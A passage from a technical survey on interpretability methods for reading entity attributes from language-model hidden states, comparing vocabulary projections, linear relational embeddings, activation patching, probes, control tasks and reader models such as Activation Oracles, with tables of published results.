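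### Ambiguous names and weak first tokens

Some misses come from confusion between entities with similar names, which Rohweder and colleagues call reference competition, rather than from how a model encodes the attribute. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the entity lens's top token is "whistlebl", apparently because the law firm Advokatfirmaet Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The last few tokens of a name seem to determine which entity the state represents, and a first name is often not enough to correct the confusion.

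Counting such cases as errors in reading occupations would be misleading, since the lens may be accurately reading a state that represents somebody else. Rohweder and colleagues see the effect when they compare individual facts within a relation. For occupation, the facts that the lens ranks well tend to be those the LRE ranks badly (correlation −0.39). The median correlation over all relations is 0.24, so even where the lens predicts which relations an LRE can read, it is poor at predicting which facts the LRE can read.

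Star names have the same problem. The top tokens for "rho01 Cnc" include "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. This ambiguity is a likely reason why patching did unexpectedly badly on constellations with GPT-J. The model names the right constellation about half the time in free text, where it can attend to every token of the star's name, but a readout of the entity state has only the last token.

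The first token of an answer can also fail to identify the answer. In the university relation, 29 of the 69 possible answers begin with "University". An LRE gets credit for that token, while the entity lens gets none because people are not known for "University". The gap between 59% and 0% in the table is therefore weak evidence about whether the state encodes where someone studied. Similarly, about 61% of the mothers and 58% of the fathers in the dataset share a first token, usually a common first name, with someone else on the same list.

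Tokenization nearly distorted the main result. OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". The LRE at first scored 100% on presidents' birth years and election years because both it and the model began every answer with a space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Without this fix, the correlation between the contrastive entity lens and LRE agreement would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

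Scoring whole answers would fix the problem with first tokens, but projections would still often return related words instead of the answer. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) tried to address this in models that process images as well as text. They read a concept from a set of tokens instead of its name alone, and report that this captures the concept better. For Busoni, that would mean counting "piano", "composition" and "violin" towards "musician". Somebody would have to choose those words for each occupation, which again amounts to writing a label list.

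### Why a missing token is weak evidence

To appear near the top of a projection, an attribute's token has to outscore tens of thousands of others. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, gives a rough threshold for this. Among $V$ tokens in $d$ dimensions, some token will line up fairly well with a random vector by luck alone. For a token to stand out from that background, its squared cosine with the state has to exceed about

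$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

For a model of GPT-J's size, this is about 0.56%, or a cosine of 0.075, which is roughly six times the typical cosine between two random directions. A logistic probe has a much easier task because it only has to tell its own labels apart.

Tuomi compared a linear probe with a vocabulary projection on "The hot dog was", where a model has to treat "dog" as food. Tuomi trained the probe on clear cases, such as "steak" and "poodle", and applied it to the word "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog". In three small models, it labelled the first as food and the second as an animal with at least 99% confidence. For the projection, Tuomi subtracted the "cold dog" state from the "hot dog" state before applying the output matrix, which removes generic tokens they share. The highest-ranked food word was at the top in Phi-2, but only around 17th in Pythia-1.4B and 60th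 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The tokens that a vocabulary projection returns depend partly on the network's random starting values. Tuomi compared five networks that differed only in those values. All five encoded the same distinction, but their top ten tokens for it overlapped by only 8%. A fact that is easy to read in one model could therefore be hard to read in another that encodes it equally well.

The Anthropic study found the same difference between probes and projections for verb tense. Past-tense sentences raised the score of a linear tense probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" ranked far down in the Jacobian lens's readout. The researchers had first removed from the probe the directions that the lens reads most strongly, so the probe was using information elsewhere in the state. The model continued the text in the correct tense even though "past" was missing from the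 top of the readout. The word appeared there when the model was asked about the tense.

For entities, Rohweder and colleagues tested what the readout lacked. An LRE adds a term that depends on the subject to a constant that is the same for every subject. For 24 athletes, they kept the constant from an LRE for sports and replaced the subject's term with the output of the noncontrastive entity lens, which had no information about the relation. The combination gave the right sport for 21 athletes, compared with 22 for the full LRE and 6 for the constant alone. For playing positions, the numbers were 18, 19 and 7, though the 18 was lucky, since other choices of examples for the constant averaged about 15.

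The entity lens therefore captured most of the information about each athlete's sport, and adding a constant was enough to recover it. The same substitution worked less well for countries, where it gave 7 of 22 capitals and the LRE gave 12. The constant comes from worked examples of the relation, so this method requires labels. Its success suggests that many of the lens's misses occur because the lens has no input specifying which attribute to rank first.

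In ordinary text, the relation can also come before the name, and then the entity state can reflect the relation. Tuomi compared Phi-2's states for "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". Subtracting the second state from the first gave words like "capitals", "city" and "location", and the reverse gave "currencies", "denomination" and "pegged". "Tokyo" and "yen" were not among the top tokens until one token later, at "is", when the answer was the next word.

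## Control experiments on selectivity

A readout can return the right attribute without reading it from the entity state. A probe may have memorised labels for particular people. A patched model may have answered from the wording of the question or from the entity's name. Any readout may have picked up a related attribute, such as a city's continent when the researcher wanted its country. In different studies, "selective" can mean that a readout avoids any one of these failures, and a control for one usually does little to rule out the others.

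### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

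$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labelling. Training on fewer sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective, because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than learning thousands of separate labels. Using fewer labels may therefore make a probe more selective, even though it reduces accuracy.

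Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. The same could be true of entity states, where early layers are closer to the raw name.

To apply the method to occupations, suppose a dataset has ten equally common occupations and several sentences about each person. In the control version, a random draw might make Busoni a dentist in every sentence. If a share $s$ of the test sentences concerns people who also appear in the training data, the highest control accuracy to expect is about

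$$s + \frac{1 - s}{10}$$

With a random split of sentences, $s$ is close to 1 and the probe can memorise each person's assigned occupation. A probe that scored 90% on real occupations and 75% on random ones would have a selectivity of 15 points. If the researcher instead holds out whole people, $s$ is zero and control accuracy stays near 10% however much the probe can memorise. A probe that scored 60% on real occupations would then have a selectivity of about 50 points.

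The comparisons between patching and probes appear to hold out whole subjects from training, so we would learn little from a control task except how often a probe guesses correctly by chance. That rate still matters for relations with few labels. Always choosing the most common phase of matter would be right at least a third of the time, so the probe's 73.8% accuracy on substance phase is less impressive than its 75.9% on athletes' positions.

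Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are a poor match for real language. The best solution to a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for any new word, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based reader scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual definition, this made it the least selective method in the study, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the states the probe reads also help to identify the words. The same problem may affect selectivity measurements of patching, which also reads states through a prompt.

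*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states. Memorised labels need a long code even when accuracy is high. Subtracting control accuracy is still common, though, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probes.

### What a name gives away

Even when the people in the test set are absent from training, a probe can still guess that someone with an Italian name is a musician. A control task can't detect this because its random labels break the link between names and occupations. A more direct check is to train the same kind of probe on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for a different task, replacing hidden states with counts of three- to five-character sequences from the input. A probe trained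 on the letters of people's names would show how well names alone predict occupation.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran a stronger version of this check by predicting the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from their names. Barenholtz compared entity states from Llama 2 7B with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it in text. Averaging the static vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.88 for Llama 2. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. On the places with an article vector, Llama 2 reached 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude.

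A probe can therefore reach most of the accuracy without any transformer, so high probe accuracy is weak evidence that the model's layers computed the attribute. This doesn't mean that Llama 2's states lack the information, since static vectors also come from text and can associate Barcelona with Spain. Llama 2 was still much more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors.

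### Asking the question without the hidden state

The simplest control for patching is the text-only baseline. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B the passage that mentions the entity, followed by the question about its attribute. The table compares the results with those from patching under any-layer scoring, and includes an experiment on reconstructed text, explained below.

| Relation | Llama, text only | Llama, patching | Llama, reconstructed text | Ministral, text only | Ministral, patching |
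|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 31 | 44 | 85 | 14 |
| Country a food comes from | 58 | 21 | 25 | 45 | 1 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 41 | 21 | 57 | 22 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 73 | 49 | 83 | 61 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 32 | 39 | 68 | 47 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 28 | 5 | 67 | 15 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 31 | 68 | 27 |

Patching scores below the text-only baseline on every relation, even with this lenient scoring. The baseline also loses points when a chatty reply doesn't reach the answer within 20 tokens. A rerun raised patching's average on Llama to 49%, but that was still well below the baseline. However, the baseline can attend to every word of the passage, while patching uses only one vector.

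Li and colleagues conclude that these facts can't show whether a readout conveys privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. That conclusion is sound but narrow. The model that answers in text also produced the hidden states, so its answer is evidence of what it knows. If Llama says that Barcelona is in Spain, the fact is somewhere in Llama. The baseline casts doubt on what patching adds, but it doesn't show whether the hidden state already held the country or the later layers recalled it.

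On the filtered GPT-J facts, the text-only score is 100% by construction, so no readout could beat it. A useful comparison would need facts that a model fails to state but that a readout can recover from the model's hidden states.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

The reconstruction experiment tests whether an entity's hidden state retains enough of the surrounding text for a model to answer the question. One model reconstructs the passage from a single layer-15 state, and an ordinary Llama 3.1 then answers from the reconstruction. Li and colleagues trained the reconstruction models on 8.8 million web passages.

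The table shows the results for T5-Base, the more accurate of two reconstruction models. Reconstruction scored significantly higher than patching on currencies and companies, about the same on foods, and significantly lower on positions, sports and constellations. It matched or beat patching on half of the relations, despite using one source layer and one answer per question. On Ministral, the equivalent average was 22% for reconstruction and 27% for patching.

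The rebuilt passages help explain the split. A passage about a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became one about a team moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. Another kept the fact that a woman was the sister of two men but changed the men's names. The rebuilt passages preserved the general topic better than the particular entity. The general topic may be enough to name a currency or a product's maker, but a star's constellation depends on exactly which star it is.

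These results show that a readout could do fairly well just by recovering the input, but not that patching works this way. The reconstructions might also contain more than the input. If a state for Busoni produced a passage about "the pianist Liszt", the model would have added the word "pianist" to the name. Li and colleagues consider such additions unlikely because they trained the reconstruction models to reproduce the original text exactly.

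The case is clearer for readers that receive the state of every token, such as LIT. Reconstructions from all the layer-15 states together were nearly word for word, and answering from these reconstructions scored 64% on average, the same as LIT.

A readout can also take its answer from the question itself. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added wrong suggestions to the prompt. When the prompt for a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin stated that the official currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was. LIT rejected a more tentative suggestion of the forint. Over the six relations, patching's accuracy fell much less than LIT's, but these tests used the single pair of layers on which patching already scored poorly, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

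### Country, continent and language

Attributes of the same entity are often correlated. If Spain is the only Spanish-speaking country in a probe's training data, the probe could identify Spain from the language alone. Only a test on a Spanish-speaking city outside Spain, such as Lima, would reveal this.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset to test whether a method can separate such attributes. It includes 3,552 cities with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, as well as people, objects, verbs and occupations. The test edits hidden states in Llama 2 7B:

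1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", and on another sentence that mentions Tokyo.
2. Copy part of Tokyo's entity state into Paris's. The method under test chooses which part, for example a set of directions that it identifies with the continent.
3. Check that the model now answers "Asia".
4. Make the same edit in "People in Paris speak", and check that the model still answers "French".

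The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes to Tokyo's value, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing would score 50%, provided the model answers every question correctly beforehand, because it never changes the target and never disturbs anything else. Scores near 50% are therefore poor. (Some of the published scores are lower still, presumably because the model gets some of the questions wrong without any edit.)

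| Method for choosing what to copy | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarially trained linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained to protect other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns its directions by making such edits during training and adjusting the directions until the answer changes as intended. It beats the linear probe, which learns from attribute labels alone. Evidently, a direction that classifies cities by country well is not always the one the model uses to answer questions about the country.

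The whole-state edit is the entry in this table most similar to inspection-prompt patching. A patched state for Barcelona includes whatever the model has stored about Spain, Europe and Spanish, and only the wording of the prompt selects among them. A simple check would be to patch the same state into questions about the country, the continent and the language, and count how often the model answers one question with the answer to another. Vocabulary projection has no prompt wording to select the attribute. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) shows how selection can fail in a different kind of readout, which ranks a fixed list of continents, countries and languages together. The correct continent ranked first for only 43.8% of the continent prompts.

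All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Results also varied by layer, with the Iso score for the country directions found by the best method rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Patching outperforms probes most clearly at early layers, where the attributes may still be entangled.

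Not every failure to isolate an attribute is obviously a fault, though. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, it might be reasonable for the model to output Japanese as the language Parisians speak. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing either the country or the language seems to unavoidably affect the other.

Later studies mostly support the advantage of supervised methods. In *MIB*, a broader benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), DAS did best at locating specific variables in hidden states, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw coordinates. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of hidden states into regions and represents each by its centre. Using only the centres, it scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country on *MIB*'s version of the city data. Coarse groupings of cities may therefore be easier to isolate than the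 country.

High scores also need checking. *HyperDAS* (2025) reports variants that reached about 94% on the city data by blending the states of several tokens. These variants failed entirely when the researchers required each edit to pair one token with one other token, as the test's design requires.

Barenholtz's coordinate probes provide another example of a correlated attribute, in this case the country a place is in. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama 2's states that linearly tracks the country, the probe's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to at most 0.01. Much of that drop was inevitable, because 96 to 97% of the variation in coordinates is between countries. What remained in the states still partly predicted the order of places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. A coordinate probe's high score therefore mostly measures how well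 it identifies countries.

An easier test for probes is to shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses it to check whether probes detect only a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The study shuffles the labels among states at the same position, retrains each probe and subtracts the new score from the original. The average differences for the two models tested were 0.284 and 0.263 in AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, so the probes detected more than position. A researcher could adapt this test to the Busoni example by shuffling occupations among people of the same nationality. A probe that detects only nationality would score as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

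### Placebo patches

Random labels don't transfer directly to patching or vocabulary projection, because neither method trains on labels. A researcher can instead give the readout an input that shouldn't produce the right answer, and count how often the answer appears anyway. For Barcelona's country, there are several ways to do this:

- Leave the placeholder "x" in "The country of x" unpatched. This measures what the question produces by itself.
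- Patch in a random vector of the same length as a real state. This checks whether any disruption would have the same effect, but the model never encounters such vectors in normal use and may produce nonsense, which makes the control too easy to beat.
- Patch in the state for Lyon and count how often the model says "Spain". This is the most demanding control, because the model receives a normal state for the right kind of entity.

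Studies of other tasks use similar placebos. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether models plan a rhyme in advance. Patching in a state from a line with a different rhyme word changed the rhyme up to 96% of the time in Gemma 3 27B. Patching in a vector of zeros, or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never did. The test used only one pair of rhyme words, but the contrast is large. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patches in states to undo the effect of a word's usual meaning when the prompt defines the word differently. States from the matching item restored all or nearly all of the lost effect, while states from other items increased the loss on average.

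For entity attributes, the placebo has to follow the same scoring rule as the real patch. Suppose that, with any-layer scoring, patching finds the right sport for 46% of athletes, and for 30% when each athlete's state is replaced by that of someone who plays a different sport. Only 16 percentage points would then depend on using the right athlete's state. This check matters most for substance phase, where a lucky guess is most likely to be correct. The nearest published equivalent is the repeated-guessing test by Li and colleagues.

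A researcher can test the selectivity of vocabulary projection by checking how highly "Spain" ranks for Lyon. Rohweder and colleagues tried a related correction, subtracting the average state of other entities before applying the logit lens, which should remove words common to all entities. They then measured how well the lens predicted which relations an LRE could read. The correlation rose on three of seven models, including from 0.21 to 0.44 on OLMo 3 7B, but fell on the other four, including from 0.47 to 0.20 on GPT-J, so subtraction does not dependably make a projection more selective.

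No published study appears to apply the same control to vocabulary projection, patching and a supervised probe. Swapping entity states would work for all three. Each readout would be given Lyon's state in place of Barcelona's, and the control would count how often it still returned "Spain". The result would show how much of each method's score comes from common answers, generous scoring or frequent labels. It would not show whether a patched model recalls the country from the name, because the swap also replaces the name. Testing that requires facts the reading model doesn't know, such as those Li and colleagues planted in one model and tried to read with another.

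## Tests against the model's own answers

The shared dataset keeps only facts that a model already answers correctly, so it can't distinguish a readout that returns the truth from one that returns the model's answer. For GPT-J, this filter removes 5,044 of the 9,696 factual triples in Hernandez and colleagues' data, and it removes far more from some relations than from others. GPT-J gives the right mother for about 183 of 994 people, but the right continent for about 800 of 947 landmarks.

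The discarded facts are the ones that could show whether a readout stays silent when the model doesn't know the answer. None of the methods does so by default. A vocabulary projection always has a top token, a probe always has a most probable label, and a patched model will usually continue with something that fits the question. (A discarded fact isn't always an unknown one, since the model's answer may be true but differ from the reference answer.)

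Without the filter, there are four possible outcomes for each fact:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Readout correct** | The state may hold the fact | The state holds a fact that the model fails to state, or the reader supplied or guessed it |
| **Readout wrong** | The readout missed the fact, or later layers look it up | If the wrong answers match, the readout follows the model; otherwise it tracks neither the model nor the truth |

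Filtered tests include only facts the model answers correctly, so they can hide differences between readouts. Suppose a model gives the right occupation for 60 of 100 people. Readouts A and B each give the right occupation for 50 of those 60. For 30 of the other 40, A gives the right occupation, while B gives the model's own wrong answer. Both score 83% on the filtered facts. If their remaining answers match neither the truth nor the model's answer, then over all 100 people A is right 80% of the time and agrees with the model 50% of the time, while B is right 50% of the time and agrees with the model 80% of the time.

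The researcher's choice of labels determines which of these targets a probe predicts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one linear probe to predict the true option and another to predict the option the model picks, and concludes that models encode answers they fail to use. Nobody seems to have trained such a pair on entity states. The agreement scores for linear relational embeddings on GPT-J cover only filtered facts, though Rohweder and colleagues seem to have kept the model's wrong answers in their tests on OLMo.

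### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked models questions such as where Napoleon was born, with an average of 5.3 questions for each of 3,472 entities. They recorded the share of each entity's questions that each model answered correctly, then tested whether a probe could predict this share from the entity state alone, for entities that were not in its training data. They read the state from the prompt "This document describes Napoleon", averaging it over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the network.

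One version of the probe was trained on the hidden state and another on its vocabulary projection, which has one feature per vocabulary token. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Features | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
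| Projection, 50 tokens only | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Last attention output | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Last MLP output | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The tie between the first two rows is what the algebra predicts. If $v$ holds the probe's weights on the token scores, then, leaving aside the rescaling steps,

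$$v \cdot (W_U h) = (W_U^{\top} v) \cdot h$$

so a linear probe on the projection is also a linear probe on the state. The result is good evidence that projection preserves the information, but it tells us little about projection as a training-free method, because both versions learn their weights from labelled entities.

The version with 50 tokens is easier to interpret. Tokens that raise the predicted accuracy tend to be meaningful words, such as "Senator" and "Players" in Pythia 12B, while those that lower it are often numbers, abbreviations and word fragments. An entity state that projects to fragments may therefore indicate that the model stores little information about the entity.

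A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 explains about 34 to 46% of the variation in accuracy between entities. With only about five questions per entity, part of the rest must be noise in the measured accuracy. The probe also doesn't show which facts the model lacks. It might predict that a model will be right about Napoleon 55% of the time without showing whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Alongside a readout, the probe would be most useful for flagging entities the model knows poorly. Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B already do something similar, declining to answer more often about entities with low scores.

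In a follow-up experiment, Gottesman and Geva produced cases where the probe and the model's answers disagreed by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. Accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18, but accuracy on other entities fell while their scores barely changed. For 85 entities chosen because of this mismatch, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When they copied the entity's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later processing, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The entity's hidden states still contained the facts that the fine-tuned model could no longer state.

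### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in models nobody had deliberately disturbed. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it had not come up, which was necessary for 64% of the questions. Each scoring method $S$ then had to rank the candidates. Its score on a question $q$ is the share of pairs, each with one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, that it puts in the right order:

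$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. Three of the methods use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the researchers ask whether the answer is correct. The fourth is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and a candidate answer.

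In the paper's example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gives "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "BMW" 0.024. Generation probability orders three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" question orders five, and the probe orders all eight.

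The probe scored higher than every output-based method in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best output-based method was 40%, ranging from 14% on Llama to 57% on Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 tries.

The probe can't be adding facts that it learned in training, because Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from its training data, and knowing who married whom in 500 couples doesn't reveal who married anyone else. They also trained it mostly on questions the model answers correctly, so that it would learn to recognise answers the model knows instead of memorising new facts.

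The probe could still have learned shortcuts. Every correct answer in its training data matches the dataset's exact wording, while the wrong ones are samples drawn at a high temperature, which makes output more erratic. It may therefore learn to prefer cleanly written names, such as the true answers that the researchers added by hand. It may also pick a plausible spouse by nationality or period, or favour manufacturers that were often correct in training. None of these shortcuts would require the model to know the particular fact.

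A second result excludes the hand-added answers. When the probe chose only among answers the model had sampled, its accuracy averaged 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for the sample with the highest generation probability. Adding the true answers raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The probe therefore gives a small gain when limited to sampled answers, and most of the 10.8-point gain over the ordinary answer depends on adding the true answers by hand.

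*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using either that model's own states or another model's. If the probes learned only which questions are easy, both kinds of states should work about equally well. On factual questions where the two models differed, probes on the model's own states did better in all nine configurations, which supports the view that they learn more than which questions are easy. On mathematics they had no advantage.

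*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that much of this seemingly hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. On a task of judging whether items are valid, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranks valid items above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, without a probe. The information is lost only when the model turns those scores into an answer. The results of Gekhman and colleagues partly fit this explanation. The "True" question was the best output-based method in every setting, and it is why the gap on Llama is so small. Some of the knowledge that looks hidden can therefore be recovered by asking the model to check an answer instead of producing one.

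This scorer also differs from a readout of an entity state because its input includes the whole question and a proposed answer, which the model can compare. A state for "Volvo B58" alone might not contain enough information to name the manufacturer.

### Prompts that push the model towards a false answer

Hernandez and colleagues deliberately created disagreements using facts that GPT-J normally gets right. One kind of prompt states a falsehood twice, for example that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They then applied the attribute lens, an LRE for the relation, to the state at the last mention of the subject (England in this example). The table shows how often the true answer ranked first or among the top three, over 11,891 prompts of each kind.

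| | First | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly", model's output | 3% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly", attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

The experiment compares attribute lenses with the model's final output. The logit lens appears only in an illustration, where it shows next-word predictions for "Bill Bradley was a" while attribute lenses show the sport he played and the university he attended. There are no logit lens scores on the distracting prompts, so this experiment can't show which of the two projections works better.

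This test clearly separates accuracy from agreement with the model. A readout that always matched GPT-J's answer would be right only 2 or 3% of the time, so the lens can score well only if its answers usually differ from the model's. The entity state evidently still points to London when the model is about to output "Oslo". But the model's output also contains some information about the right answer, which is among its top three tokens 41% of the time with repeated falsehoods.

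Because GPT-J has learned all these facts, the experiment covers only one of the cases that filtering excludes. It can't show what the lens returns when a model hasn't learned the fact. More generally, *LUMOS* (2026) criticises both behavioural tests and probes because they rarely check what was in a model's training data. One way round this is to train a model on invented facts.

### Facts planted in one model and read by another

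Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on three versions of a dataset of biographies and interviews of invented people. In the first, people's attributes fit their names, so someone with an Egyptian name might come from Egypt. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy ones. They then used a copy of the original model to read the fine-tuned model's states. This table shows accuracy averaged over six attributes for Llama 3.1 8B.

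| Version | Question in text, untouched model | Patching | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT, the reader that Pan and colleagues trained to answer questions about hidden states, loses nearly all its accuracy when names no longer hint at the attributes. When LIT and patching were used to read states from the model fine-tuned on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. Both tended to give the attribute stereotypically associated with the name instead of the one the model had learned.

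The zeros in the last row are cases where the model answers correctly and the readout is wrong. A reader that hasn't been trained on the fantasy biographies is unlikely to name a country that exists only in them. Li and colleagues therefore trained both the model and the reader on fantasy biographies, using the larger set of 200 people from their comparison with a probe. They also tried the reverse, training the reader, but not the model whose states it read, on the biographies.

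| Model under study | Reading model | Patching | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | Untouched | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the facts | Trained on fantasy facts | 35% | 24% |
| Untouched | Trained on fantasy facts | 37% | 27% |

The first row comes from the smaller dataset, so the jump from 0% to 35% partly reflects the shorter list of possible values. The last two rows are more comparable, and they are the strongest evidence against these readers. LIT and patching both scored no lower when the model under study had never seen the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the reader identifies the name and answers from its own knowledge.

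This changes how to interpret patching's ten-point lead over the logistic probe on the same data. The probe was trained only on labels for other invented people, which give no information about the favourite sport of the person being tested, so any score above the rate for guessing common values must come from the states. The probe's lower score is therefore better evidence about what information the fine-tuned model contains, although it is weak evidence that the probe recovers much of it.

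### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on much more varied data than LIT was trained on. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions in plain language about hidden states placed in its prompt. Its roughly one million training examples include questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involve predicting the words before or after a state. None of the examples use states from fine-tuned models.

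For a test, the team built their own version of the shuffled data, with 100 invented people. Shuffling changes Ahmed Hassan, for example, from an Egyptian who likes koshari to an Italian who likes jollof rice. The team trained models on 500 texts about each person and ran them on "My name is Ahmed Hassan". They then gave the oracle the states of all the tokens in that sentence and asked it about his attributes.

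On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. The untrained reader is a form of patching, but it adds each state at a single early layer, so any-layer scoring does not inflate its score. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, and always answering with one of those values would be right 3 to 5% of the time. Patching may therefore have extracted no information from the states here.

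Three to five examples per value are also too few to train a probe, so the test doesn't show whether oracles beat probes. Karvonen and colleagues cite the 25% that Li and colleagues' probe reached, but that result came from a different dataset with fewer possible values.

The facts are shuffled and the oracle never trained on them, so it can't be answering from its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' reader could. But it might be better than an untrained model at giving a short, plausible guess. Giving the oracle states from the original model, which was never trained on these people, would measure how well it does by guessing.

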